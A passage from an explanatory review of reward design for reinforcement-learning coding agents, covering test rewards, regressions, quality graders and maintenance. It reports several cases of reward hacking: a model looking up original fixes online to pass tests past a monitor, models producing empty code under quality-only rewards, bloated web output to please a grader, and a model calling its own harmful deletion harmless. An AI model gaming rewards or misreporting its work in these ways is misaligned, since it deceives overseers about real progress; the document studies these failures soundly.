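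The same small term has a much larger effect on an easy issue. If all four patches pass, test rewards alone give every patch an advantage of zero, and the model learns nothing. If two of the four are clean, adding the quality term gives the clean patches an advantage of +1 and the bloated ones −1, as big a difference as between passing and failing. A term of 0.001 would do the same, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the differences. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the company behind Cursor, gives this as the reason for not dividing by the standard deviation. Without the division, the advantages would be +0.05 and −0.05.

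Applying the quality term to failing patches as well would be risky. If every attempt at a hard issue fails, an empty patch might score best because it contains nothing to criticise.

### What the pass-to-pass tests protect

The last patch in the table fixes the issue but gets −1 because it breaks an old feature. Test rewards therefore penalise some regressions, and a badly weighted reward can even favour preserving existing behaviour too strongly.

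Rewarding an agent for the share of tests it passes can favour doing nothing, because most of a project's tests check old behaviour. With 95 old tests and 5 new ones, an agent that changes nothing earns 0.95, while one that passes all 5 new tests but breaks 10 old ones earns 0.90. When Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained agents with this reward in *CodeLift*, the average penalty for a regression was 3.71 times the average reward for progress. More than half of the positive advantages went to patches that left the pass rate unchanged, and the agent's performance soon collapsed.

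CodeLift groups tests that pass and fail on the same patches, and gives more weight to groups that few patches pass. This brought the ratio of penalty to reward down to 1.08. A small Qwen model trained this way resolved 38.3% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 34.6% under the all-or-nothing reward.

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, instead base the reward on the share of requested checks that pass, but give no reward if any old test fails. An agent that meets 3 of 12 requirements gets a reward of 0.25. One that meets all 12 but breaks one of 100 old tests gets 0, so it can't gain reward by breaking old behaviour to add new behaviour. The researchers, who work at the data company Surge AI, trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 tasks. The model's score rose from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE, a benchmark of new features that is unrelated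 to Together AI's agent of the same name.

In one benchmark task, the model had to stop a website's elements from jumping around as pages loaded, while keeping everything visitors could see. Before training, the model stopped the jumping partly by deleting two components, and in its final review it called the deletion harmless. After training, it first noted what had to stay, then kept both components. Mehta and colleagues chose such examples from tasks the model had newly learned to solve, so the examples don't show how much rarer regressions became. Regressions had limited room to fall anyway, since 84% of the untrained model's failed attempts on DeepSWE had broken no old tests. The 700 command-line tasks in the training set have no pass-to-pass tests at all.

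This protection covers only the behavior that the tests check. In CodeThread, the agent that forgot to store the time of the latest heartbeat passed every existing test, and would have earned the full reward here too.

Agents can also earn the reward without working out the fix themselves. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a model that learned to look up the original fix online or in a project's history. Across three versions of SWE-bench, 28.6% of its attempts passed the tests after using a shortcut that the team's monitor flagged. When the team penalised flagged shortcuts during training, that share fell to 0.6%, and the share of attempts that passed without a flagged shortcut rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

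### Costs that arrive after the reward

Training on a task ends when the tests have run. The agent earns its reward for the `day == 31` patch, the training program discards the project, and the agent never has to add the quarterly view on top of its shortcut. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* points out that one-off benchmarks also fail to measure how a patch affects later work.

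Training might still favour maintainable code indirectly, for example if clear code passes hidden tests more often. In very long tasks, agents also face some of the later problems caused by poor code within a single attempt. In *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026), agents build complete projects from a specification, so an agent that structures its first module badly has to work with it while writing the rest. However, such tasks only involve writing new code, and the requirements don't change once the project is finished.

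A reward over a series of changes would capture more of this maintenance work, but it would take much more compute. Suppose an agent writes eight patches for one issue, and the developers want to know how each patch affects the next four changes. A single continuation could fail by bad luck, so they run four from each patch. That takes 8 + 8 × 4 × 4 = 136 attempts instead of 8. Even single long tasks take so much compute that Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, predict the final reward from the early part of an attempt. Their method scored 1.9 points higher than training on full attempts and used about half the tokens. A similar predictor might estimate maintenance work, but someone would first have to collect data on how much work later changes take.

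The developers would also have to work out which change is to blame when a later one fails, a problem known as credit assignment. The fifth change might fail because of a careless edit in the second, or because of a new mistake. Lowering the reward for the whole series would penalise the good changes in between. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Kwai, calls group comparisons too coarse even for one long task. Kwai's training uses an additional model that receives the final test results and estimates how well the work was going at each step.

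CodeLift handles the problem within a single task by running the hidden tests on intermediate versions of the code, so an early edit that fixed something keeps its credit even if a later edit spoils it. This needs an average of only 2.35 extra test runs per attempt. But it wouldn't reveal technical debt in the second patch that causes trouble only when the fifth task requires something new. To detect such debt, the developers could give the same later task to the same agent on each of the eight patches, much as SWE-Maintain does with two versions of a project.

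The tests for later tasks would have to accept any reasonable earlier design. If they required particular names or inputs, as some in SWE-Maintain seem to, agents would learn to guess what the original developers had called things. SlopCodeBench's tests avoid this by running the finished program from outside.

It is also unclear how to score the rest of a series after one change fails. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of several rounds on the same code, stops at the first failure and gives no credit for later rounds. It is meant to measure whether agents preserve working code, not whether they recover from broken code. As a training reward, this rule would produce little data on late changes, since an agent that passes each round 60% of the time reaches the fifth round only 13% of the time. The agent would also never practise repairing its own mistakes, although inherited failures account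 for most of the loss in SWE-Maintain.

The Qwen team's training on conversations with users comes a little closer to using later feedback. The team collected 125,528 sessions in which professional engineers worked with a coding assistant, and a language model labelled each reply from the engineer as positive, neutral or negative about the work just done. Training then made work that drew positive replies more likely and work that drew negative ones less likely. The resulting model resolved 59.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% after ordinary training on the same kind of data. But each label applies to the assistant's latest response, so a complaint about an older shortcut would probably penalize the wrong work, and the labels miss problems that appear after the session.

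### Rewards for code quality

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, finds that most rewards cover only some aspects of code quality. Static measures can cover more of them with little compute. For example, *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) includes Pylint's 0-to-10 score among its rewards.

*Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025) gives the most encouraging result for this approach. The researchers built a library of quality measures and trained one model with it and another without. The first model's code scored higher on those measures, and experts who didn't know which model had written the code also judged it better. It was correct at least as often as the second model's code.

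Quality measures are easy to game when they are the only reward. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a systematic review, describes a model that was trained on quality alone and produced empty code or comments. Even with tests in the reward, a static quality measure could lead to clutter like the trivial wrappers that GPT-5.4 wrote in SlopCodeBench.

Language models can assess qualities that static measures miss. *SWE-RM* trains a model to score attempts because test results can't distinguish between two patches that both pass. In NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a language model's scores replace tests for repairs to projects that the training program can't run. This raised the trained model's score on SWE-bench Verified by one to two points. The KAT-Coder training also uses a model to assess how the agent works, including whether it runs suitable tests after a fix. That habit could prevent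 many inherited failures.

Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, describe a quality reward in unusual detail. In their system, which the phone maker Xiaomi used to train its MiMo models, a grading agent examines all the attempts at a task together and can run its own checks. It scores each passing patch from 1 to 5 on five criteria:

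| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Suitable approach | 30% |
| Precise implementation | 25% |
| Minimal changes | 20% |
| No unintended side effects | 15% |
| Consistency with the codebase | 10% |

The system then moves credit from the weaker passing patches to the better ones. It doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the two passing patches in the calendar example would start at +0.5 each. If the clean patch ranks in the top tier and the other is only untidy, the clean patch ends up at about 0.54 and the other at about 0.46. If the other contains a large rewrite that nobody asked for, the scores are about 0.78 and 0.18. Training still makes the patch with the rewrite more likely, because it passed the tests.

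The researchers trained MiMo-V2.6-Flash with and without the grader. After 28 steps, the model trained with the grader scored 62.2% on DeepSWE, and the one trained without it scored 50.2%. The run without the grader had scored 58.5% at step 20 and deteriorated from there, which accounts for part of the gap.

To compare quality, Dong and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review attempts at 30 tasks without telling it which version had made each one. The version with the grader averaged 4.03 out of 5, and the other averaged 3.70. Among patches that passed the tests, those from the version with the grader had an average win rate of 69.8%. But the reviewer applied the same five criteria as the reward, so the result mainly shows that the model learned to meet those criteria. Nobody changed the code afterwards to see whether it had become easier to maintain.

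The criteria also count unrelated refactoring as a fault. KAT-Coder's developers similarly prefer small patches when they select training examples, and the Composer 2 report says a strong agent should make only the changes a task needs. This should help prevent unrelated rewrites like the one that made a later task fail in ChainSWE. But an agent also loses credit for cleaning up a neighbouring function. These quality rewards teach agents to leave less mess, but may make unrequested perfective maintenance even rarer unless some training tasks ask for it.

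### Whether graders prefer longer and more visible output

The clearest evidence comes from the Qwen team's work on web pages. One grader, a language model, scored pages from their source code and screenshots. During training, the models learned to write more and more CSS and JavaScript because this raised their scores. The team then tried a grader that clicks through the running page. The output stayed about the same length, and the models did better in testing.

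Human graders had a similar weakness. They tended to prefer pages that looked impressive but didn't work properly, though a detailed checklist reduced the problem. So both people and models can reward appearance over function. But appearance is part of the job in web design, and the experiment didn't test whether graders undervalue maintenance.

Model graders are sensitive to presentation in other ways too. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) found that the graders' choices between pieces of code changed with cues in the prompt, even when the code stayed the same.

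If rewards encouraged visible output in repository work, agents' patches should contain a lot of unnecessary code. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) confirms that they are at least longer than the developers' own patches on SWE-bench Verified.

The length of an agent's patch is a poor guide to how much of it is unnecessary. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) examined 7,660 successful attempts by 18 models, 6,728 of them on SWE-bench Verified. On that benchmark, 61% of the extra edits added tests and 13% added documentation, both of which usually help later maintainers. The agents' code scored 0.887 on a measure of how much of it was needed, slightly above the developers' 0.864. On DeepSWE, where the tasks are larger, most of the extra edits were code, but the agents' code was still at least as necessary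 as the developers'.

About 11% of the agents' code on SWE-bench Verified was unneeded, and most of that changed the program's behavior. The measure appears to rely on tests, so it may also count useful refactoring as unneeded, which could explain part of the developers' lower score.

Researchers disagree about where the unneeded code comes from. *TRIM* (2026) links it to agents' repeated rounds of editing and testing before a patch works. It adds that nobody trains agents to find the smallest set of changes that solves the problem. Goel and colleagues found that agents wrote almost none of the unneeded code during debugging steps. This is evidence against the idea that the code is left over from debugging, but it doesn't rule out a lack of training as the cause.

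### Whether the reward causes poor upkeep

A direct test would train two copies of the same model on the same tasks, one with test rewards alone and the other with an added reward for quality or for later changes. The same agent would then extend the code that each copy had written. The 2025 GRPO study and Xiaomi's experiment did only the training step, and both suggest that the reward affects how graders rate the code. *Beyond Passing Tests* found no well-documented study that used a learned model of readability and maintainability as a reward and then measured the result independently.

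Without the second half, other explanations are still possible. The human code that models learn from may contain few examples of some kinds of maintenance, as the Shape of Code blogger suspects for mass edits to the Linux kernel. In SlopCodeBench, a prompt asking for cleaner code reduced structural erosion without retraining, so instructions also account for some of the erosion.

Companies' reports often leave out the details needed to settle this. Cursor says it rewards coding style, but its account of these rewards omits their weights and any comparison with a model trained without them. It does say that the model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments during training, and that the team sometimes added rewards to correct such habits. Cosine, another company that trains coding models, describes a reward that combines correctness with a grade for quality, but the description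 alone doesn't show that the method works.

Chen and colleagues suspected that training explains why the rankings of providers' models in SWE-CI changed as later rounds counted for more, and Orlanski similarly guessed that training explains GPT-5.4's small functions. To check either idea, outsiders would need to know what each company rewarded, how much each part of the reward counted, and which tasks the company used in training.
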